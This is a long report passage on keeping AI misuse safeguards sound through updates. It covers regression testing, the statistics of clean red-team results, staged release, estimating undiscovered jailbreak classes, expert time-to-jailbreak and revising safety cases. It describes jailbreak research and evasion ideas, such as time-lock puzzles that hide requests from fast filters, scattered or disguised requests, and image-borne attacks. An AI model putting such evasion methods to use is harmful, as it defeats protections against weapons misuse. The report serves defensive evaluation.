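RCAT made little difference to robustness flips. In the update with 126 newly vulnerable images, it reduced the number to 120. Over ten updates it lowered the rate by an average of 0.18 percentage points, fewer than four images in 2,000, and the rate rose in three of them. RCAT did reduce errors on unaltered images by 1.62 points. An earlier method, which preserves the old model's correct answers on unaltered images only, raised the rate of robustness flips by an average of 11.05 points. Protecting users from changes in ordinary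 accuracy can therefore make the system much easier to attack.

Some of the same researchers later found regressions in malware detectors. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, report that up to 3% to 6% of previously detected malware escaped after an update. They also show how this differs from forgetting, which is a change in the average. When the previous version was the best so far,

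forgetting = share of examples newly wrong − share newly right.

Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 old malicious apps. After one update, it misses 1 app it used to catch and catches 3 it used to miss. After a different update, those numbers are 7 and 9. Either way it now catches 92, so the total shows no forgetting, but the second update makes it miss seven apps it used to catch. These regressions matter because attackers often reuse old malware or change it slightly. A penalty like the third term of RCAT, applied to ordinary detection instead of attacked images, cut them by up to half.

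A new version of a language model can also be less robust on average than the previous one. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was less resistant than Fable 5 to the two families of automated attack used on both. The attacking model changed between rounds, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

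Flips between versions are harder to count in language models because the same prompt can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Running each prompt only once on each version would therefore record many flips that are due to chance and miss some real ones. The team should run each prompt several times on both versions and compare the attack success rates.

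A team could run fewer tests if it could predict which inputs the new version will handle worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried this with ordinary questions, not attacks. The new version's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions, while differences between the probabilities the two versions gave the same text helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every update. Such signals may help a team decide what to test first, but they don't justify skipping the rest of the suite.

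### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the updated system blocks every attack in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. To show a blocking rate above 99%, like the one Anthropic reported for the bypass of Fable 5, a team needs 299 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to 473 trials, and two raise it to 628. To show a rate above 99.9%, the team needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

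The team should fix the number of trials in advance. If it keeps adding trials after each failure until the result looks good enough, the 95% figure no longer holds. The team also shouldn't use the common margin of error based on the normal distribution, which is zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that method for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples.

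A single safe answer wrongly marked as a failure adds 174 trials to the number required. Maple and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tended to make this mistake, marking safe answers as unsafe. People should therefore read every reported failure and a sample of the passes.

### Why near-identical prompts count for less

Testers often write a few templates and fill each with many different requests. If the system recognises a template, it will probably block every prompt built on it, so the 25th prompt adds little to what the first one showed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics:

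effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ).

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical test in which the system blocks all 300 prompts, 25 from each of 12 templates.

| Similarity of results, ρ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
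|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Even a small similarity more than triples the bound. With ρ at 0.1, the team would need about 1,020 prompts to show a blocking rate above 99%. It can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because all the results are the same, so it has to use tests that earlier versions partly failed or assume a cautious value. Writing more templates is usually better than adding prompts to each one.

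The same problem affects the MLCommons benchmark, which reworks just 24 harmful requests for each kind of harm. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason for not yet publishing each model's results by kind of harm. The test of Claude Code described earlier showed that repeating a prompt doesn't solve the problem.

The bound also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Real attackers look for prompts that work, and once they find one they can use it repeatedly. A system that blocks 99% of test prompts from a known attack class can therefore block a much smaller share of real attacks from that class.

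### False positives at ten million requests a day

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them daily, or 3.65 million a year.

The chance of a false positive grows with the length of a task. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, a conversation with 20 requests has a 2% chance of at least one, and an agent that makes 500 model calls to finish a job has a 39% chance. For an agent, the team should therefore measure how many harmless tasks the update interrupts, as well as how many requests it blocks.

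Measuring such low rates takes a large sample. When Sharma and colleagues tested their constitutional classifiers on 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. A count that small could easily have been several higher or lower by chance. At ten million requests a day, the same rate would mean 38,000 extra refusals daily. In a sample of 100,000 harmless requests, a true rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false positives, give or take 20, which is precise enough for most decisions.

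The sample must also resemble current traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals for their later system during its first week in production. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, which would be 5,000 requests a day in the example. Measuring live traffic avoids relying on an outdated sample, but some users will have been wrongly refused by the time the team sees the result.

An overall rate can hide heavy blocking of one group, as with biology questions on Fable 5, so the team should calculate separate rates by subject, language and type of customer. It should take extra samples from small groups, because a random sample of all traffic may contain few of their requests.

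### Testers who can respond to the update

Studies such as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that attackers can adapt to and get past most published defences, including many that do well against fixed sets of known attacks. A regression suite is a fixed set, so passing it is weak evidence that an update will withstand attackers who adapt to it.

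Testers should attack the complete updated system and see how it reacts. They must be free to change their approach in response, as often as they like within an agreed amount of time. The team should also tell them what it changed, because attackers may work that out. If the team gives testers a list of prompts to try or forbids certain approaches, the tests will cover only the weaknesses the team has already thought of.

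The testers' skill greatly affects how many weaknesses a test finds. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes FAR.AI's tests of leading models, compares a random search through combinations of jailbreak techniques with a search guided by experts. On the two models that proved vulnerable, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A team that relied on the random search would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable those models were.

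The results need a different measure from those of a fixed test, because each attempt depends on the last, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply. Cunningham and colleagues count serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which lets them compare campaigns of different sizes. They include only testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused, because participants who mostly sent harmless messages would have made the system look more robust. A team can also record how long skilled testers took to find the first working attack. If they find none, the result depends heavily on their skill and how long they tried.

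When testers find a weakness, the team should add their prompts to the regression suite and have the testers start again on the repaired version, preferably with some new people among them. If the team trains on the prompts and only repeats the same test, it will probably pass, but the test will no longer show how the update handles unfamiliar attacks.

### Setting the release bar

Thorough testing takes time, and the old vulnerability stays open until the update is released. Suppose the attack does an amount of harm d each day and further testing would take t days. Let q be the chance that the testing would uncover a serious fault in the update, and F the harm that this fault would do after release. Waiting is worthwhile if

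q × F > d × t.

With invented figures d = 10, t = 3, q = 0.1 and F = 500, waiting avoids an expected harm of qF = 50 but allows dt = 30 from attacks, so the team should finish testing. If the team could limit the harm from a faulty release to F = 100, waiting would avoid only 10 and still allow 30, so it should release the update now. A temporary block that stops most attacks lowers d and gives the team more time to test. The figures will usually be guesses, but writing them down makes people who disagree about the release say which guess they dispute.

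Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that nobody yet has a good method for setting them. One workable rule is to require every update, however urgent, to pass a short list of tests. The list could include the reported attack, fresh variants, the automated part of the regression suite and a large sample of harmless traffic. Adaptive testing can continue after an urgent release if the team sets a deadline for it and keeps the temporary block in place until then. An update that isn't urgent should wait for all five tests.

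People are most tempted to skip precautions when making urgent repairs, as engineers did at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. According to Cloudflare, on December 5, 2025 it was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a critical vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so engineers took the supposedly harmless step of switching the tool off, using a system that applies changes everywhere within seconds rather than gradually. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* reports that this caused a 25-minute outage affecting 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small complete* says the company has since made configuration changes safer and revised its emergency procedures.

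### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

A team can limit the harm from a faulty update by introducing it gradually. In shadow running, the new classifier scores live traffic alongside the old one, but only the old one's decisions take effect. Reviewers then read a sample of the requests on which the two disagree, so they can find false positives before any user experiences them. Shadow running can't show how attackers or users will react to the new decisions, and it is less suitable for agents, because the new version can't act without affecting the real world.

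A staged release applies the update to a small share of users first. If those users send 1% of the ten million requests a day, the new version handles about 4,200 requests an hour. At the expected false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly block about 4 of them in the first hour. If the true rate were 1%, it would block about 42, and the team could stop the release before most users noticed anything.

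Staged release is much less useful for finding attacks that an update fails to stop. If a service receives ten serious attacks a day and sends 1% of its traffic to the update, the update will receive about one every ten days. The other 99% of traffic still goes to the vulnerable version. If the company assigns requests to versions at random, an attacker only has to repeat the attack to reach the old version. Assigning whole accounts is better, though an attacker can open several. For a severe attack, the company should give the update first to the accounts that look riskiest and move through the stages in hours.

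Rollback means returning to the previous version when an update goes wrong. Before release, the team should decide what will trigger a rollback, who can order it and how long it may take, and should practise it. Rolling back a security update also brings back the vulnerability it fixed, so the team needs a fallback that combines the old version with the temporary block, and should test that too.

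Sheng and Lu suggest a partial rollback, in which the old model handles only the inputs that the new one is likely to get wrong. This could preserve accuracy on ordinary questions, but an attacker who learns what triggers the switch could use it to reach the old model, which still has the weakness.

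## Estimating the risk from attacks not yet found

An update can pass every test and still fail against a class of attack that nobody has tried. A team can't test for such an attack, but it can try to estimate how likely one is to appear and how much work it would take an attacker to find it.

### What a clean record covers

In January 2026, Anthropic published unusually strong test results for its newest classifier system, which uses the probes described earlier. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, testers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. To succeed, a tester had to use a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

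The 3/n rule from the previous section gives an upper bound of about 0.0015% per attempt, or one success in 66,000. But the rule applies only if the attempts are independent. There was one every 32 seconds of testing on average, so most were presumably small steps in a longer search. The bound is much higher if a whole search counts as one trial.

| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
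|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 198,000 | 0.0015% |
| 30 hours of work | 58 | 5% |
| 100 hours of work | 17 | 16% |

The two longer periods come from tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe. One tester took 30 hours to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the January system, and another took 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak of an earlier version.

That high-risk vulnerability also makes the record slightly worse than the headline result suggests. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This attack didn't count as universal because it missed at least one question, so it must have got answers to six or seven. But elsewhere the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and this attack arguably meets that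 definition.

A record of no successful attacks can be very misleading, as the previous version of the system shows. The bounty programme's 569,000 attempts on that version produced no universal jailbreak, which gives an even lower upper bound on the success rate, 0.0005% per attempt. But the outside experts mentioned earlier found universal jailbreaks in it with automated tools.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to judge the strength of the evidence from a clean record. Suppose a team of testers would break a vulnerable system in 90% of campaigns and a sound one in 10%. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the system is vulnerable by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, testers would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's rate of harmful answers was 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the testers would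 instead break a sound system in 85% of campaigns, a clean campaign reduces the odds by only a third.

Anthropic's testers had found four universal jailbreaks in the first version of the classifiers, after an average of 27 hours, so their methods could find weaknesses of that level. But they missed the ones that the outside experts found in the later version. Their results on the January system are therefore good evidence about attackers who search the way they did, but much weaker evidence about experts with better tools.

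On February 17, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS describes it as the strongest method so far for attacking models whose internals the attacker can't see. The January testers worked before AISI published the technique, so their record isn't evidence of how well the classifiers resist people who use it.

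In April, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of work. OpenAI reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including requests to agents over several exchanges. The company then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. The result shows how quickly skilled testers could still break a leading developer's defences. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because GPT-5.5 has different safeguards from Claude and the test covered a different subject.

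### Counting the classes seen only once

A defender who has collected many attacks can use them to estimate how many are missing. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, cites a survey in which 102 researchers collected 129,494 insects and other arthropods from half a hectare of rainforest. They identified 6,144 species but probably missed others living there.

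The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If n is the number of specimens and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once,

chance that the next specimen is a new species ≈ f₁ / n.

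Suppose a company has received 200 reports of jailbreaks, and 12 of them each describe a class that no other report describes. The chance that the next report describes a new class is about 12/200, or 6%, because those 12 are the only reports whose class would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199.

A related formula uses f₂, the number of classes seen exactly twice, to estimate the number of undiscovered classes:

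f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2·f₂).

If eight classes appear twice, the estimate is 144/16 = 9 undiscovered classes. Böhme also gives a formula for how the chance of a new class changes after m more reports:

(f₁ / n) · (n·f₀ / (n·f₀ + f₁))^(m+1).

After another 200 reports, this falls to 0.06 × (1,800/1,812)²⁰¹, or about 1.6%. By then the company could expect to have seen about seven of the nine missing classes.

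Software testers use the estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each kind of program behaviour, such as reaching a particular line of code, counts as a species. If no input has caused a crash so far, a crash would be a new species, so the next input is no more likely to cause a crash than to reveal a new species. In an example from *STADS* (2018), the estimated chance of a new species fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. An engineer willing to accept a risk of one in a million per input could have stopped by then.

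The limit applies only to an attacker with similar or fewer resources than the tester and no better a fuzzer. It also excludes faults that the fuzzer can't trigger, such as Böhme's example of a fault in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. Similarly, testers who use only typed prompts learn nothing about attacks hidden in images. The limit also excludes failures that the fuzzer triggers but doesn't recognise.

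The estimate also assumes that each input is drawn independently from the same distribution, but many modern fuzzers learn from earlier results, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and develops estimates that allow for it. Those estimates are meant for an engineer deciding when to stop a search, whereas a company defending a language model usually can't observe how attackers search, or even how many are trying.

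Reports of jailbreaks break the assumption in several ways. If someone publishes a jailbreak and 300 people report it, the company in the example has 500 reports and the estimate drops from 6% to 2.4%, although just as many classes remain undiscovered. If the company blocks a common class, attackers will look for others, so the next report is more likely to describe a new class than the estimate suggests. A method like AISI's can produce attacks that could not have been predicted from the earlier reports. The count also leaves out jailbreaks that people keep secret.

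The estimate also depends on how the company defines an attack class. If it treats requests in verse and requests in song lyrics as separate classes, more classes will have only one report, which will raise the estimate. The company should set its definitions in advance and count only one report from each independent source.

With those precautions, the estimate is useful for planning. If ten reports arrive each week and each has a 6% chance of revealing a new class of attack, a new class will appear about every 12 days on average. The chance of at least one in the next 14 days is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%. A company with a 14-day grace period should therefore expect a new class before it has finished repairing the last one, and staff its team accordingly.

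### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures go unseen in testing because they are rare, even though the attack behind them is well known. A test might contain a few thousand prompts, while a popular service receives billions of requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to predict such failures from a test in which none occurred.

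The same prompt may produce a harmful behaviour only once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. Two prompts that both failed in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest ones.

Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the probability to expect for the most successful of n prompts. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n,

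−log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n.

In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log Q(n) by the same factor. The invented example below uses a factor of two, so the number of zeros halves at each step.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
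| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

A developer who tried 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But measuring each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer would reveal the trend, and extending the line would predict that some prompt among the first million would produce one about a third of the time. In practice, the method fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

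To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it would make the developer overconfident.

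Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time.

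The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions of requests a deployed model may receive. The models, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, are also old. More importantly, Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in use would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers wouldn't adapt. The forecast can therefore show how a known class of attack will behave at scale, but not whether a new class will appear. The researchers also suggest using it to monitor live traffic. If the highest elicitation probability starts to rise, a team could act before the first harmful answer.

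### How long experts need

Another approach is to measure a defence by the work needed to break it. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. His team at AISI broke the first in about 10 minutes using an already public attack, but needed over seven hours to break the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The report also says that AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

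| System and subject | Time AISI needed for a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| One model in 2025, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, cybersecurity, April 2026 | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, single exchanges, June 2026 | hours |
| Fable 5, long agent tasks, June 2026 | days |

The gap between subjects exists because companies concentrate their work on a few serious harms. Davies thinks this work, rather than the models' growing intelligence, explains most of the improvement. In a public competition that AISI helped run, the models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. If he is right, a developer can't expect a smarter model to need less defending.

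Davies calls the time taken to find a jailbreak a rough measure. A single result is especially unreliable. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour, a jailbreak that took six hours is consistent with an average of 2 to 117 hours (a 90% interval). The time also depends on the testers' skill, tools and knowledge of the defence, so times from different teams aren't comparable. A developer should have several teams attack each version independently, under the same conditions each time.

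Hours of human work also become a less useful measure as computers do more of the searching. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Few attackers could afford that much computing, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak, while the developer has to find as many as possible.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average instead of 2.4, but 12 attempts still take very little time. These rates cover only the model's own refusals, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and avoid an account ban.

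### Can any filter be complete?

All these measures are based on the assumption that some attacks will get through, which two theoretical results support. The proof by Apostol Vassilev mentioned earlier concerns finite sets of guardrails. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about filters that check prompts before a language model sees them.

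The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a computation that nobody can shorten. If a harmful request is locked in a puzzle that takes a minute to solve, a model that can compute for a minute can read it, but a filter that has to decide within a second can't. If the puzzle also looks like the random details in ordinary prompts, the filter can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

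The theorem concerns filters that run much faster than the language model they protect and let most innocent prompts through. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It doesn't rule out a filter as slow as the model, though the paper argues that such a filter would defeat the purpose, because the developer could train a new model instead. The proof also relies on a specially constructed model, and the paper acknowledges that this model's behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a fast prompt filter that works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that a particular deployed model has such a weakness or that anyone could find it. It also applies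 only to filters that read the prompt. Probes and classifiers that read the answer have more information and need a separate analysis.

### Whether repairs can keep up

Both past experience and theory support the doubt that patching can ever catch up with new attacks. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress over the previous two years, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks. He expects this to continue and thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents.

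Others think a defence needs only to make attacks impractical. Anthropic's stated aim, described in the first section, is of this kind. CNAS accepts that every model is vulnerable in principle, because training can only approximate the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. It argues that developers can still make attacks much harder in practice, and cites the January record as evidence.

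A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 that scattered a request through a longer text and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who relied on such answers would often be misled. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that weaken the model less.

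The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because patching is one way to make attacks take more work. Without patches, an attacker who finds one jailbreak can use it indefinitely. If finding a new jailbreak takes H hours of work and the developer blocks each one after L days, an attacker has to work an average of H/L hours a day to keep having one that works.

| Hours to find a jailbreak | Days until the developer blocks it | Work needed to keep access |
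|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 26 minutes a day |
| 6 | 2 | 3 hours a day |
| 100 | 14 | about 7 hours a day |
| 100 | 2 | 50 hours a day |

With the figures in the first row, one expert could easily find new jailbreaks as fast as the defender repairs them. With those in the last row, it would take more than six people working eight-hour days. Halving the repair time increases the attacker's work as much as doubling the time needed to find a jailbreak, and it may be easier.

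The calculation assumes that each repair blocks the whole attack class. If it blocks only the reported prompts, the attacker may find a working variant in minutes. Better automated tools also reduce H, and attackers who share their jailbreaks divide the work between them. A developer can check whether repairs make the system harder to break by asking the same experts to break it again after each one. If the second jailbreak takes them much less time than the first, the repair was probably too narrow.

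Making attacks more expensive is a good enough defence against fraud or spam, where an attacker needs continuing access and has to make a profit. It is less reassuring where one success is enough, as with weapons, because a well-funded group may be willing to pay for hundreds of hours of work. It offers little protection for models whose weights anyone can download. Davies reports much less progress there, since attackers can alter the model directly to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot update copies that have already been downloaded.

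## Revising the safety case, the approvals and the reports

After a team repairs a system and estimates the remaining risk, it still has to justify keeping the system in service. Managers, regulators and customers accepted the earlier version because of an argument that it was safe, and a new class of attack may have made part of that argument false. The team has to revise the argument as well as the system, and it may need permission for the change.

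### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to AISI, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds a fourth requirement, the scope within which the argument holds. For example, a safety case for a chatbot doesn't cover the same model once it can send email.

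*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help a novice build a weapon, and reports that 50 testers failed to get such help. The argument is that the testers were at least as capable as any novice. If that turns out to be wrong, the test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim.

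Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers in industries that use safety cases start writing them during design and keep revising them until the system is taken out of service. Feakins and colleagues object that developers of leading AI models write safety cases mostly for the decision to release, and argue that a model is safe because testing found nothing wrong. They also warn of "paper safety", where people fill in the safety case as a form to approve a decision they have already made. A safety case written only for release gives a team little help when someone later finds a new attack.

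A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes would defeat that claim. For a defended AI system, a new attack class is often a defeater because it shows that earlier tests covered less than the developer thought.

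### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the whole argument for an imaginary AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't increase the expected harm from misuse by more than a limit T. They concentrate on novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

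Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get answers to them, in any wording and order, with any help a novice could find or buy. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model) and plots how many requests each tester has had fulfilled against the time spent.

Banning testers' accounts would repeatedly interrupt the testing, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds the time testers would have lost to each ban. A separate red team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The combined results give E(r), the total time a person needs to get past the safeguards for r requests.

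An "uplift model" then converts time into harm. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice would make each day to the unguarded assistant. Let p_pre(t) and p_post(t) be the chances of success after t days with the unguarded and the guarded assistant. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

A novice using the guarded assistant makes the same progress but takes longer. If 50 requests would take 10 days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the novice needs 40 days.

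The yearly risk in each situation is

R = a · D · (average of p(t) over the times t that novices are willing to spend),

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected harm from a successful one. The model's result is U, the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve of the unguarded one, evidently a misprint.)

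The table below uses invented figures and safeguards that double the time a novice needs.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 40 days | 20% | 0.2% | 3% | 1% |
| 80 days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 2.3% | 0.64% |

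With 10 attempts a year and 1,000 units of harm from each success, the yearly risk is 14 units with no assistant, 64 with the guarded assistant and 230 with the unguarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds 50 units and the unguarded one adds 216. If T is 80, the developer may release only the guarded assistant.

Nearly half of the guarded assistant's risk comes from the 10% of novices who keep trying for 80 days. Nobody can measure how many such people there are, so the developer has to ask experts. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but it lets people who disagree with the result say which number they would change.

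### Responding before the risk crosses the limit

Red-team testing continues after release. The testers look for new techniques online and can buy them on black markets, as real attackers might. If the model predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The month works like the grace period Δt in the first section, but the limit applies to expected harm instead of accuracy.

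Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards to see whether a one-month repair is fast enough. Harm doesn't reach its new level at once, because novices still need weeks or months to finish what they are attempting. In the simulation, the yearly risk took three months to exceed the limit. A developer that needs one month for the repair therefore has two months to notice the problem. In the first section's example, the attack went unnoticed for 60 days, which would use up all of that time.

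The simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt harm, or when. A widely publicised jailbreak might well attract more people, which would give the developer less time. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that a month is too long if a jailbreak could let someone cause great harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

The imaginary developer also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours by training them on newly discovered jailbreaks. The safety case therefore has to justify the process that keeps changing the system, as well as the system's state at release. To test this process, the developer makes several variations of a successful jailbreak, gives each to a different tester, and measures how many requests each tester fulfils before patching stops them. If patching fails on most of the variations, the developer can't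 count on quick updates when it estimates risk.

### Working through a defeated premise

The estimate is reliable only if the red team's attacks are representative. Suppose the testers used only typed text, although the assistant also accepts images. Someone then publishes a method for putting a harmful request into an image, and the method gets answers to nearly every request in the test set with little effort.

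The hours the testers recorded for text are still correct, but a novice can now get past the safeguards in much less time. The defeated premise supported the claim that the tests were cautious. The estimate of risk depended on that claim, and the top claim depended on the estimate. With the invented figures above, the added risk would rise from 50 units towards 216 over the following months.

| Stage | Claim the developer can defend | Evidence |
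|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | The assistant adds at most 80 units of harm a year | Text-only tests, which gave an estimate of 50 |
| On discovery | None yet | The image attack removes most of the delay |
| After containment | The same limit holds while only verified users can submit images | The text tests, plus tests of the identity checks |
| After the repair | The same limit holds with images open to everyone, until a set review date or a defeater | New tests with text, images and both together |

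The claim after containment is narrower, but the developer can defend it quickly because the old text tests still apply. The claim also needs new evidence that novices can't get verified accounts and that verified users aren't dangerous themselves.

The final version of the safety case would be more durable if it stated which attack routes the red team covered and gave evidence that the developer would notice and contain an unfamiliar attack before the risk crossed the limit. The argument would then depend on how fast the developer responds, which it can test with practice exercises. If the developer only added images to the tests and declared the red team representative again, the next new route would invalidate the same premise.

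Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a standard card that lists how it was found, which version and component it affects, how severe it is, what the repair does, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. In this example, the remaining risk might include untested audio input, and any new input type would reopen the question. The card also includes rejected arguments, so later reviewers can see why the team dismissed a concern. The researchers based the card on 46 papers and applied it to two systems, but haven't yet tested it with users.

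### Indicators that an argument has gone stale

A premise in a safety case can stop being true without anyone noticing. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases to address this. As Lee and colleagues describe the idea, the developer connects claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, so that a change in the system or its use prompts a partly automated revision of the argument. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

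For the imaginary assistant, the indicators might look like this.

| Indicator | Claim it supports | When to review the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that testers need to fulfil half the requests | Safeguards delay attackers enough | The figure falls 20% below the one in the safety case |
| Time since the last full red-team campaign | The evidence is current | More than 90 days |
| Reports that describe a new attack class | The tests cover the known routes | Any confirmed report |
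| Time from a report to containment | The company can respond in time | More than 30 days |

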